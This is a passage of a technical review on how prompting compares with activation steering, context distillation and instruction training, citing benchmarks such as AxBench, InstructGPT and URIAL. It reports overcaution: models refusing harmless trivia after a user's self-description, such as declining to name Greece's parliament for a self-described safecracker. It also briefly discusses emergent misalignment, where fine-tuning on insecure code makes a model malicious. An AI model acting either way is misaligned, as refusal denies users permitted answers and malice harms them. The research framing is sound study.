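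Changing one token may have a lasting effect because it alters the text. In one example, steering led the model to begin with "Sorry", and a response that begins this way will usually continue as a refusal. The plain-text answers are harder to explain this way because they come after reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect lasts because of the written words or because of some lasting change in the activations.

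### AxBench and the advantage of prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with a range of steering methods on the instruction-following versions of Google's Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It tested two layers of each model, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from a list of features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction can serve as a steering vector, and another language model writes a label for it.

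Wu and colleagues trained the methods that required training on 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. They tested each method on ten everyday requests per concept, using half to choose the steering strength and the other half for the final score.

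A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (C), addressing the request (R) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F), or 0 if any grade is 0

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the request is for a recipe. A fluent recipe that mentions the bridge naturally scores 2. If the answer is only loosely related to the request (R = 1), the score is 1.5. A fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the request scores 0.

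| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average over all four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuned correction to weights) | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and produce the concept) | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
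| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

Prompting beat every steering vector, and its lead over ReFT-r1 was much larger on the 9-billion-parameter model. AxBench also tested how well each method detected a concept in a text. A linear probe ranked texts with the concept above texts without it 94% of the time, but its direction scored only 0.098 when used for steering. A direction that is useful for detecting a concept may therefore be ineffective for steering a model toward it.

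### Results that narrow or reverse the gap

Part of the gap came from how researchers had built the vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte ran AxBench at layer 20 and found that a constant vector trained to imitate prompted activations scored 0.903 on Gemma-2-9B, nearly three times the difference-in-means score. PSR applied at all layers beat prompting on both models, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger. It scored higher because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant to the request.

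Poor labels also limited how well sparse autoencoders steered. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled the features with tags people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With labels from several of the sites, steering scored about as well as Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but still below prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier concepts.

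Averaging leaves accidental differences in a vector, such as a shared topic. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) try to remove them by comparing each concept with many others. They subtract the average over all the concepts, then keep only the part of the vector along directions in which the target concept varies more than the others do. In one test, about 90% of the training examples came from a single group of topics. This bias cut the score by 46% without the filter and by 12% with it.

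Their results for Gemma-2-9B show how much the ranking of methods depends on the test. The AxBench scores in the table are out of 2, and the others are out of 100.

| Method | AxBench concepts | Truthful and informative answers | Personality traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompt | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference in means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
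| Filtered vector | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting was ahead only on AxBench. Even the plain difference in means did better on the other three tests, and on the truthfulness test prompting made the answers worse than they were with no steering. But Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering methods separately for each concept, while the prompt was a short instruction to focus on the concept. A more carefully written prompt might have done better.

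The comparison also depends on how specific the goal is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested goals at three levels of detail. A broad goal might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to do so by describing decisions as one's own, and the most specific one to use the word "self-authored". For personality goals on Gemma-2-9B, a difference-in-means vector scored 3.10 out of 4 at the broad level, slightly above the 2.99 for a prompt without examples. At the most specific level, the vector scored 0.05 and the prompt 3.17. A trained vector scored 2.12 at that level, still well below the prompt. A difference-in-means vector is computed from averages over many texts, so it captures their general tendency but may lose a particular word that a prompt can include directly.

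AxBench's scoring leaves out most possible side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. It combined eleven measures of harm into one average. No activation steering method made the model express the concept more strongly than the prompt did without also doing more harm on this average.

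PSR shows the trade-off between concept strength and relevance most clearly. On Gemma-2-2B with English requests, its all-layer version raised the concept grade (out of 2) by 1.31 points but lowered the relevance grade by 0.48. The prompt raised the concept grade by 0.96 and lowered the relevance grade by 0.11. Someone who needs the concept as strongly as possible might accept PSR's larger loss of relevance. The verdict also depends on weighting all eleven measures equally, and a user who cares about only a few of them could reasonably prefer a different method.

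Yang and colleagues also took the methods trained on English examples and tested them with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the prompt kept all of its improvement in the overall score, PSR kept 92% and the difference in means kept 46%. The steered models usually still expressed the concept, but their answers became less relevant and often less fluent.

### What these tests can say about base models

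AxBench and the later benchmarks compared the methods on instruction-following models. Jørgensen and Hansen note that this can make prompting seem an unfair baseline. An instruction to mention baseball would work less well on a base model, though a prefix that imitates the start of an article about baseball could still work well. It is therefore unclear from the benchmark scores whether steering or a well-chosen prefix gives better control of a base model.

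*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) connects the two methods in an experiment on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. It studied "caving", in which a model gives in to a cue in the prompt. The researchers put eight turns of generic dialogue before a set of prompts and computed the average change in activation at the position where the answer begins. They then removed the dialogue and added this average change as a vector at a single layer. The rate of caving on held-out questions rose from 18% to 53% or 62%, depending on the layer, while a random vector had almost no effect. A vector computed from the difference between the base model and a fine-tuned version raised the rate to 87% or 88%. A single direction seems to capture much of the effect of a few turns of dialogue on this base model, and it points partly the same way as the change made by fine-tuning.

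## How instruction training took over the work of the prefix

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a long prefix to turn base models at the AI company Anthropic into rudimentary assistants. The prefix consisted of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which a person asks for help and an assistant replies politely, helpfully and accurately. The user's request followed in the same format, so the most likely continuation was another such reply. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations quickly, before the team had built any tests.

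The conversations eased a problem that had made base models hard to use. A prefix works only if some believable document would continue it with the text the user wants, and for many requests hardly any such documents exist. Someone who needs a bug-free program with an exact set of features can list them, but on the web such a list is usually followed by more requirements, a discussion, or buggy code. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on chatbot psychology, adds that people who begin a text almost never want just any plausible ending. A transcript of an expert assistant, however, can plausibly continue with an answer to almost anything.

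### What the fourteen conversations changed

Askell and colleagues tried the prefix on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their main test used about 200 pairs of replies, written to check whether a model favours the more helpful, honest or harmless one. Scores rose somewhat with model size even without the prefix, and were higher and rose faster with it. Harmlessness improved too, although the assistant never refuses a dangerous request in any of the prefix's fourteen conversations. The Bayesian account would predict this, because a character who is polite and accurate throughout is also likely to decline to help build a bomb.

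On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the gain was slight and limited to the largest models. A prefix made of TruthfulQA questions helped much more, which suggests that the models lacked information about what kind of answer the test required.

On two sets of Python problems, the prefix made small models clearly worse but improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. The prefixed version also changed the request and began the assistant's reply with a claim that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. That claim may explain some of the improvement. A test of toxic language has a similar weakness, since the prefixed models also received an explicit request for non-toxic text.

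Most of the prefix's benefit may come from its first conversation. Contractors preferred replies written with the full prefix over those written with a single conversation only 56% of the time for the 13-billion-parameter model and 53% for the largest. Askell and colleagues left out models with no prefix because these would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the end of a reply.

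### Context distillation

The fourteen conversations filled most of the 8,192 tokens that these models could process at once, leaving room for about 1,500. Fine-tuning the model on the conversations would free that space, but it doesn't have the same effect as keeping them in the prefix. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with these numbers in its prefix predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on them learns that documents tend to start at 1 and count upward, so it does not predict 64 at the start of a new document.

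Context distillation trains the model to behave without the prefix as it would have behaved with it. If C is the prefix, X a text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the model in training, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions:

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the fourteen conversations before a sample of text. Half the samples came from ordinary pretraining data and half from questions and answers on Stack Exchange.
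2. Run the 52-billion-parameter model and store its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities.
3. Show the model in training the same text without the conversations.
4. Adjust its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the stored ones.

Suppose that, after some question, the prefixed model assigns a probability of 80% to an answer and 20% to another question, while the model in training assigns 20% to the answer and 80% to the other question. The loss is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. It falls to 0.09 when the model in training assigns 60% to the answer, and to zero when the two models agree.

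On many of the tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prefixed ones, though contractors preferred the prefixed version about 53% of the time. The smaller distilled models had an extra advantage because they learned from the largest model's probabilities rather than their own.

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to be enough in the long run. They worried that a prefix could only make a model imitate a blend of its training text. For example, an assistant should be honest about its own abilities, but a model imitating a helpful person may falsely imply that it can book a flight.

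### InstructGPT and the prefix it competed with

OpenAI's InstructGPT went further by training on human judgments of the model's own output. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. From the rankings, a second network learned to give each completion y of a prompt x a reward r(x, y), such that

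p(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned from the written answers:

objective = r(x, y) − β × log [p(y | x) / p_dem(y | x)]

Here p_dem is the demonstration-trained model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The final version also mixed in some ordinary pretraining. Without the pretraining, the objective is highest on average when p(y | x) is proportional to p_dem(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), which has the same form as Bayes' rule. If one completion's reward is 2β higher than another's, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e², or about 7. This training therefore mostly promotes completions that the model could already have produced, unless the reward is large enough to make up for a very low initial probability.

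Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Part of that advantage is that GPT-3 often did not attempt the task. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix to get it to follow instructions. Two of them each spent an hour looking for good prefixes and submitted two, and the team used the one whose completions earned the highest reward. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this prefix 71% of the time. The prefix already prompts GPT-3 to answer, so this figure comes closer to measuring what else training adds.

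By a rough calculation, the prefix closed about half the gap. A preference of 85% corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1, and 71% to odds of 2.4 to 1, which is about half as large on a logarithmic scale. A longer search might have found a prefix that closed more of the gap. But the researchers chose this one with a reward network trained on thousands of rankings, which an ordinary user of GPT-3 would not have had.

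The test prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. But the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, or with judges who had produced none of the training data.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. These models did only about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix. Fine-tuning on the contractors' written answers to about 13,000 prompts produced a better model, probably because those prompts were closer to what customers wanted. Standard tasks like these were a small part of customers' use, with classification and question answering making up only about 18%.

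Training also made some instructions more effective. When a TruthfulQA prefix told the models to answer "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to decline where it might have been wrong, and did this better than GPT-3. InstructGPT could also follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although its training included very few examples of either.

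### The same prefix after training

The invented example of careful and careless sources shows why a prefix that once helped a lot may now seem to do nothing. Careful sources had a prior of 10% in the base model. Suppose instruction training raises this to 95% and changes nothing else, so careful sources are still right 90% of the time and careless ones 50%.

| Starting probability of a careful source | No prefix | Prefix 20 times likelier from a careful source | Prefix 20 times likelier from a careless source |
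|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (base model) | 54% | 78% | 50% |
| 95% (after training) | 88% | 90% | 69% |

The helpful prefix adds 24 points to the base model's expected accuracy but only about 2 to the trained model's. Training has multiplied the odds of a careful source by 171 for every prompt, much more than the prefix could. Careless-looking text (last column) lowers the trained model's expected accuracy by 19 points but can barely lower the base model's, which is already close to the worst case.

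This picture is incomplete. The prefix still has to specify the task, since a trained model can't infer from its training that the user wants a sonnet. The example also keeps its ceiling of 90%, but real training can improve the sources themselves by rewarding a correct proof or a working program that no source would have been likely to write. Concentrating on one kind of source isn't always an advantage either, because it can make the model's output less varied.

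### How close a written prefix can come

If instruction training mainly changes which source the model imitates, a good enough prefix should make a base model nearly as useful as an instruction-trained one. Support for this idea grew in 2023, when researchers produced a strong assistant by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. They proposed that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

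Bill Yuchen Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Llama 2 Chat generate answers, then checked how the base model ranked each token in them. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". One answer contained the fact the user had asked for, "Chihuahua", which the base model also ranked first.

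The agreement is partly a result of the method. At every position, the base model was given the chat model's preceding words, which act as a prefix for the rest of the answer. The two models differed most in the first few tokens, where this prefix was shortest. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% of positions is still about 16 places where the base model would probably have written something else, and any of them could have led to a different answer.

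Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed prefix, URIAL, to supply this style. It describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three solved examples, using 1,011 tokens in total. The example answers open warmly, go through numbered points and end with a summary. In one example, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathises, explains the ethical problem and suggests alternatives.

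OpenAI's models scored the responses to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prefix, against 4.44 for its developers' fine-tuned version. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.74 with the prefix and 4.67 after its developers' training. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.33 with the prefix and 4.47 after training, but its base version scored only 2.90 with a plain template and 3.18 with ordinary solved examples. Style evidently mattered a great deal, though the scoring also rewarded clarity and engagement, which the prefix's examples display. Lin and colleagues did not recommend replacing training in every case, and thought it might still be necessary for code, mathematics and agents.

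### The gap on later models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried the same prefix on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, a test in which each request has a follow-up and a GPT-4 judge scores both replies out of 10.

| Model | First reply, base with prefix | First reply, trained | Second reply, base with prefix | Second reply, trained |
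|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prefix beat the developers' training on first replies from the two older models, which were also in the original study. On Llama 3 and GPT-4 it was at least a full point behind. The prefixed scores for first replies hardly differ between the four models, while the trained scores rise by more than a point and a half. Later developers were apparently getting much more out of post-training, and a fixed set of three examples could not keep up. (The judge may also favour replies that sound like GPT-4's.)

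Second replies were worse, perhaps because the prefix contained no follow-up questions. Adding follow-up questions to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the trained version's 7.73. Adding more high-quality examples also helped, but the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the sampling settings explained part of URIAL's success. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies without any examples and 7.00 with the prefix. At higher temperatures the base model did much worse, while the trained model did about equally well at every setting. One effect of training is therefore to make good answers likely enough that the model still gives them at higher temperatures.

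The content of the examples mattered more here than in the experiments with random labels. Zhao and colleagues took a six-example prompt for Llama-3.1-8B and paired each answer with the next question. The score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, on a scale that starts at 1. A prompt with only the answers scored 6.98. Mismatched pairs are strong evidence of a document in which replies ignore the question, and a base model continues that pattern.

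Prompting with examples and fine-tuning on the same examples produced first replies of nearly equal quality, provided the examples were good. Fine-tuning was clearly better for second replies. The comparison used at most 4,000 examples, far fewer than developers train on.

*RIDE* (2025) chose its examples more systematically, and with them the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 outscored the instruction-trained version on three datasets. This is a real success for prompting, but the instruction-trained v0.1 was a fairly weak baseline. It scored 6.85 on MT-Bench across both replies, while the next instruction-trained version, v0.2, scored 7.64.

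### How much training adds

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the dispute a common measure. It defines the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that gets the model to a chosen level of performance. Such a program can include a prompt, training examples or a change to the weights. On mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from pretrained models. Before post-training, reaching the high performance that pretraining makes possible often took megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training it took less than one kilobyte.

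URIAL's prefix is 671 words long, or about four kilobytes, and a megabyte of text would fill a long book. If the last part of a model's performance requires megabytes, that is too much for anyone to write into a prompt. This would explain how a short prefix can come so close to a trained model and then stop improving. On this measure, training can make an ability much easier to reach even when the base model already had it in some form.

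Evidence from inside the models is mixed too. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text it has read, but not for the model as a whole. From the middle layers onward, post-training had its effect at the positions after the text, where the model prepares its answer. In some models, including Gemma 3, less information was available at the answer position after post-training than before. The paper also cites earlier work in which the gains from post-training kept growing with the amount of data, which would be surprising if the model were only learning a format.

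Marks and colleagues mention two experiments on whether fine-tuning can teach a new skill. In one, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities. In the other, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. The answer probably depends on the skill and the amount of training, so neither result settles what happens in a large assistant.

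### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues start from the fourteen conversations, which made a helpful assistant the most probable character in the text. Under their persona selection model, post-training further refines this character. In the formula for prompting, training mostly changes which characters c get the most weight in an assistant's turn. They consider a stricter version of the model, in which fine-tuning is only Bayesian updating and each training example is evidence about the character, too strong.

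The theory explains some odd results of fine-tuning. A model that learns to use archaic names for birds also starts to write as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and says that the United States has 38 states. The training examples never mention states, but a person who uses those names probably lived in that century. Emergent misalignment has a similar explanation, since someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious.

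Activations provide more direct evidence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) computed steering vectors for character traits from unfinished base models. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the post-trained model, so training had kept those directions and changed how strongly the model expressed the traits. Other researchers found a direction for assistant-like behaviour that already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

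Instruction-trained models still continue documents when the chat format is missing. Claude Opus 4.6, given only a request for a poem about cats, treated it as text inside a data file and wrote the rest of the file. In such models, the labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns serve as a prefix and do much of what a 4,600-word prompt once did.

One experiment is evidence against the strict view that instruction training changes only the assistant character. In it, a user says they will give the model a harmless task if a coin lands heads and ask for help with mass poisoning if it lands tails, but the message stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across many variants of the test, its base model usually gave heads and tails about 50% each. The missing word is part of the user's message, so if training had changed only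 the assistant character, the two results should have stayed about equally likely.

Critics doubt that the evidence is as strong as it looks. One commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues argued that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and poorly trained, so a model that learned to write it and stayed friendly would also have fitted the theory. The reply was that the holes in the training examples look deliberate, and that the theory only requires malice to become more common than it was. Both points can be right. If 1% of programmers are malicious and they are 20 times as likely as the others to write such code, seeing it raises the probability of malice from 1% to 17%, which is a large increase but still leaves the innocent explanation at 83%. The theory predicts the direction of the change, but it can't predict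 the size unless somebody estimates those rates before the experiment. The commenter accepted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

"Selection" is also an awkward word for the earliest chatbots. As *LLMs roleplay characters* points out, their training data contained fictional robots but nobody who behaved as the developers wanted, so the model had to infer what sort of person would behave that way. Later models' training data includes a great deal of text about earlier chatbots.

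A more serious doubt concerns reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards any behavior that succeeds. Another commenter expected heavy training of this kind to distort the assistant until it no longer resembled any character from pretraining. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls the theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behavior. Marks and colleagues agree that much more post-training could produce goals that belong to no character, since networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples. They had not noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an impression, not a measurement.

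## How much wording still matters for instruction-following models

A prompt can locate the task, signal the quality or role the user wants, and supply information the model lacks. When a tenant writes to an assistant, "summarise" names the task, "you are an experienced housing lawyer" signals quality, and the lease and the tenant's preferred leaving date are information. Instruction training makes much of the first two kinds of wording unnecessary, since the model already treats its input as a request and answers as a competent assistant, but the prompt still has to include the lease. As a rough test, a detail counts as information if a capable person new to the job would need it too.

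If this is right, the craft that early GPT-3 users called prompt programming should matter less than it did, but making complete requests should matter just as much. Experiments on mathematics mostly support this. Experiments on roles and paraphrases give more mixed results, because wording that carries no useful information can still change the answer.

### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested the most famous piece of prompt wording, "Let's think step by step", mainly on text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model. They began the model's answer with this sentence and let it write out its working, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and took the next words as the answer. The comparison prompt put a similar phrase straight after the question, leaving no room for working.

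Adding the sentence to the prompt raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of maths problems. Solved examples helped much more when they showed their working, a method called chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. On GSM8K, eight examples with bare answers gave 15.6% accuracy, and eight with working gave 48.7%. The sentence did not help with common-sense questions, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

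At least one large gain in the study by Kojima and colleagues had little to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% when the prompt asked for reasoning. But the comparison prompt, which didn't ask for reasoning, scored 54.3% when they changed its closing phrase to "The answer is".

Developers have since trained models to write out their working unprompted, for instance by rewarding them for correct final answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes this as a shift from "a prompting problem to a training problem". In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the old sentence still adds on GSM8K for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It added 2.3 points for both Qwen2.5 and the maths-specialised Mathstral,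 and 14.1 for Llama 3.1.

One of their examples suggests why Llama gained most. The problem combines 9 litres of a drink that is two-thirds water with 15 litres of one that is three-fifths water, so the mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water. Given only the problem, Mathstral went through the steps and answered 15. Llama began with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through its explanation, and then went back to 16. When a model writes its answer first, that answer is in its prefix while it explains, and a text that opens with 16 usually ends with 16. The sentence leads the model to write out its working before it gives an answer.

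### What worked examples still do

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked examples still improve reasoning in instruction-following models. They used models from several families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the comparison tests only the effect of the examples, not whether asking for step-by-step reasoning still helps.

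Cheng and colleagues found that examples in the prompt gave strong models no advantage once the scoring program read the model's boxed answer. The usual program took the last number in the output instead, which was often a different number. Examples that ended with "So the answer is" had seemed to help because they led models to finish in a form that program could read. The researchers tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, and nearly all did about as well as no examples, or worse. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, seldom helped either. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, so the reasoning in them can't have contributed much.

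Older and weaker models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, still clearly benefited from worked examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models lack reasoning patterns that newer ones acquired in training, so they depend more on the prompt to supply them.

Examples can lower accuracy. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% when given example solutions from GSM8K's training set, compared with 83.8% when given only the problem. It scored up to 83.6% with example solutions it had written itself, so most of the loss seems to come from imitating someone else's way of setting out a solution. Qwen2.5's best score with the dataset examples was only a point below its score without them.

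Examples still convey format, though a sentence of instruction can usually tell an instruction-following model what a base model had to infer from examples. GSM8K puts a special marker before each final answer, and one of the scoring programs looked for that marker. With a single example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% by this method. When Pushkin and colleagues instead asked the model to restate its final number, the score was 86.9%. Sixteen examples raised the marker-based score to 81.1%, while one example plus a written instruction about the format raised it to 83.3%.

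### A prompt that helped one model and hindered the next

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts for GSM8K problems on successive OpenAI models. The first gave only the problem, and the second added a request to think step by step. The third, which Khan called sculpting, told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and required it to show all its arithmetic, use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense.

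On GPT-4o, the rule-heavy prompt scored 97% and the step-by-step prompt 93%. In one problem, a host buys 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and answered 9 bags instead of 12 for 16 guests. The rules prevented this error. On GPT-5, the step-by-step prompt did better, scoring 96.36% against 94.00% for the rule-heavy one. Khan attributes this reversal to the rules interfering with ordinary reading. With the rule-heavy prompt, GPT-5 treated the price as ambiguous in a problem where a lemonade seller charged "the same price" on Tuesday.

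The GPT-4o result is weak evidence because it rests on a lead of four problems out of 100. If the two prompts were equally good and differed on only four problems, the same prompt would win all four one time in eight. The GPT-5 result covers 1,317 problems, and a gap of 31 is unlikely to be chance, although Khan ran each prompt only once. It is less clear which model was tested, because the paper gives its identifier as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", a date about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Some of the published cases also don't fit the explanation, including one presented as a failure of the step-by-step prompt even though the model answered correctly.

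The paper's title also claims more than its results support. GPT-5 solved exactly as many problems with the rule-heavy prompt as with no added prompt, and asking it to work step by step still reduced the wrong answers from 79 to 48. The table compares these results with the earlier GSM8K results.

| Model | Without a step-by-step request | With it | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 10.4% | 40.7% | 34% |
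| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 43% |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 20% |
| GPT-5, as Khan identifies it | 94.0% | 96.4% | 39% |

The request's benefit has mostly disappeared when measured in percentage points, but it has not declined steadily as a share of the remaining errors. A model that solves 94% of GSM8K problems can gain at most 6 points, so the benchmark is now a poor test of how much a prompt can add. The first row also overstates the benefit, because the 2022 comparison prompt required an immediate answer, while the later models could show their working.

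### Expert roles and irrelevant details

Telling a model to act as an expert is probably the most common prompting advice. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested it on nine instruction-following models and 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. Some expert roles were fixed for each task, such as "expert in biology". A language model generated the others to suit each question, at one of three levels of specialisation.

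An expert role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. The share of tasks where it helped was at most 37%, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a moderately specialised expert. With a very specialised expert, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. Across all the models, each step up in specialisation improved performance by about 0.8 percentage points, and each step up in the persona's education by about 0.7.

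Irrelevant details had larger effects. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues told models that their name was Kai or that their favourite colour was green, accuracy dropped by almost 30 points in some cases. Depending on the model, names or colours significantly affected performance on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse. Larger models were no more robust to these details.

These shares overstate the effect of a typical name or colour, because for each task the researchers compared the worst of twelve names, or the worst of six colours, with the score for no persona. If names made no difference and each independently had a 2.5% chance of looking harmful by luck, the worst of twelve would look harmful about 26% of the time. However, a separate analysis that pooled all the irrelevant personas still found a significant loss, so picking the worst persona cannot fully explain the result.

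The invented example of careful and careless sources had the same asymmetry after training. But a favourite colour is hardly evidence of carelessness. Perhaps any persona moves the model somewhat away from the default assistant, the character that training made accurate, but this study did not test that. Telling models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the largest ones and made the smaller ones worse.

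Details about the user can also affect accuracy. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, put a user's self-description before factual questions whose answers do not depend on who asks. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 40% without a description, 48% when the description suggested someone likely to ask such a question, and 18% when it was unrelated. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 53% to 44% with an unrelated description, and its score on general trivia hardly changed.

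Many of the wrong answers were refusals. When a user who claimed to be a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model declined to help with safecracking, although it correctly answered Greece without that description. In a sample of 2,000 questions where a user's description of themselves changed whether the answer was correct, the most common pattern was a claim not to know something the model could otherwise answer. These are failures to elicit knowledge the model had, and they occurred even though a standing instruction told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant.

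### How much paraphrases change the score

Prompt sensitivity is the extent to which results change when the wording changes and the meaning does not. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measures it as the standard deviation of a model's score over K versions of the same instruction:

S = √[ Σ (Mₖ − M̄)² / (K − 1) ]

Here Mₖ is the score with version k, and M̄ is the average score. If three wordings score 70, 74 and 78, S is 4 points.

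*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a study that found gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning, which differed only in details such as spacing and capitalization. Another study found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the instruction-following version of Llama 2 70B.

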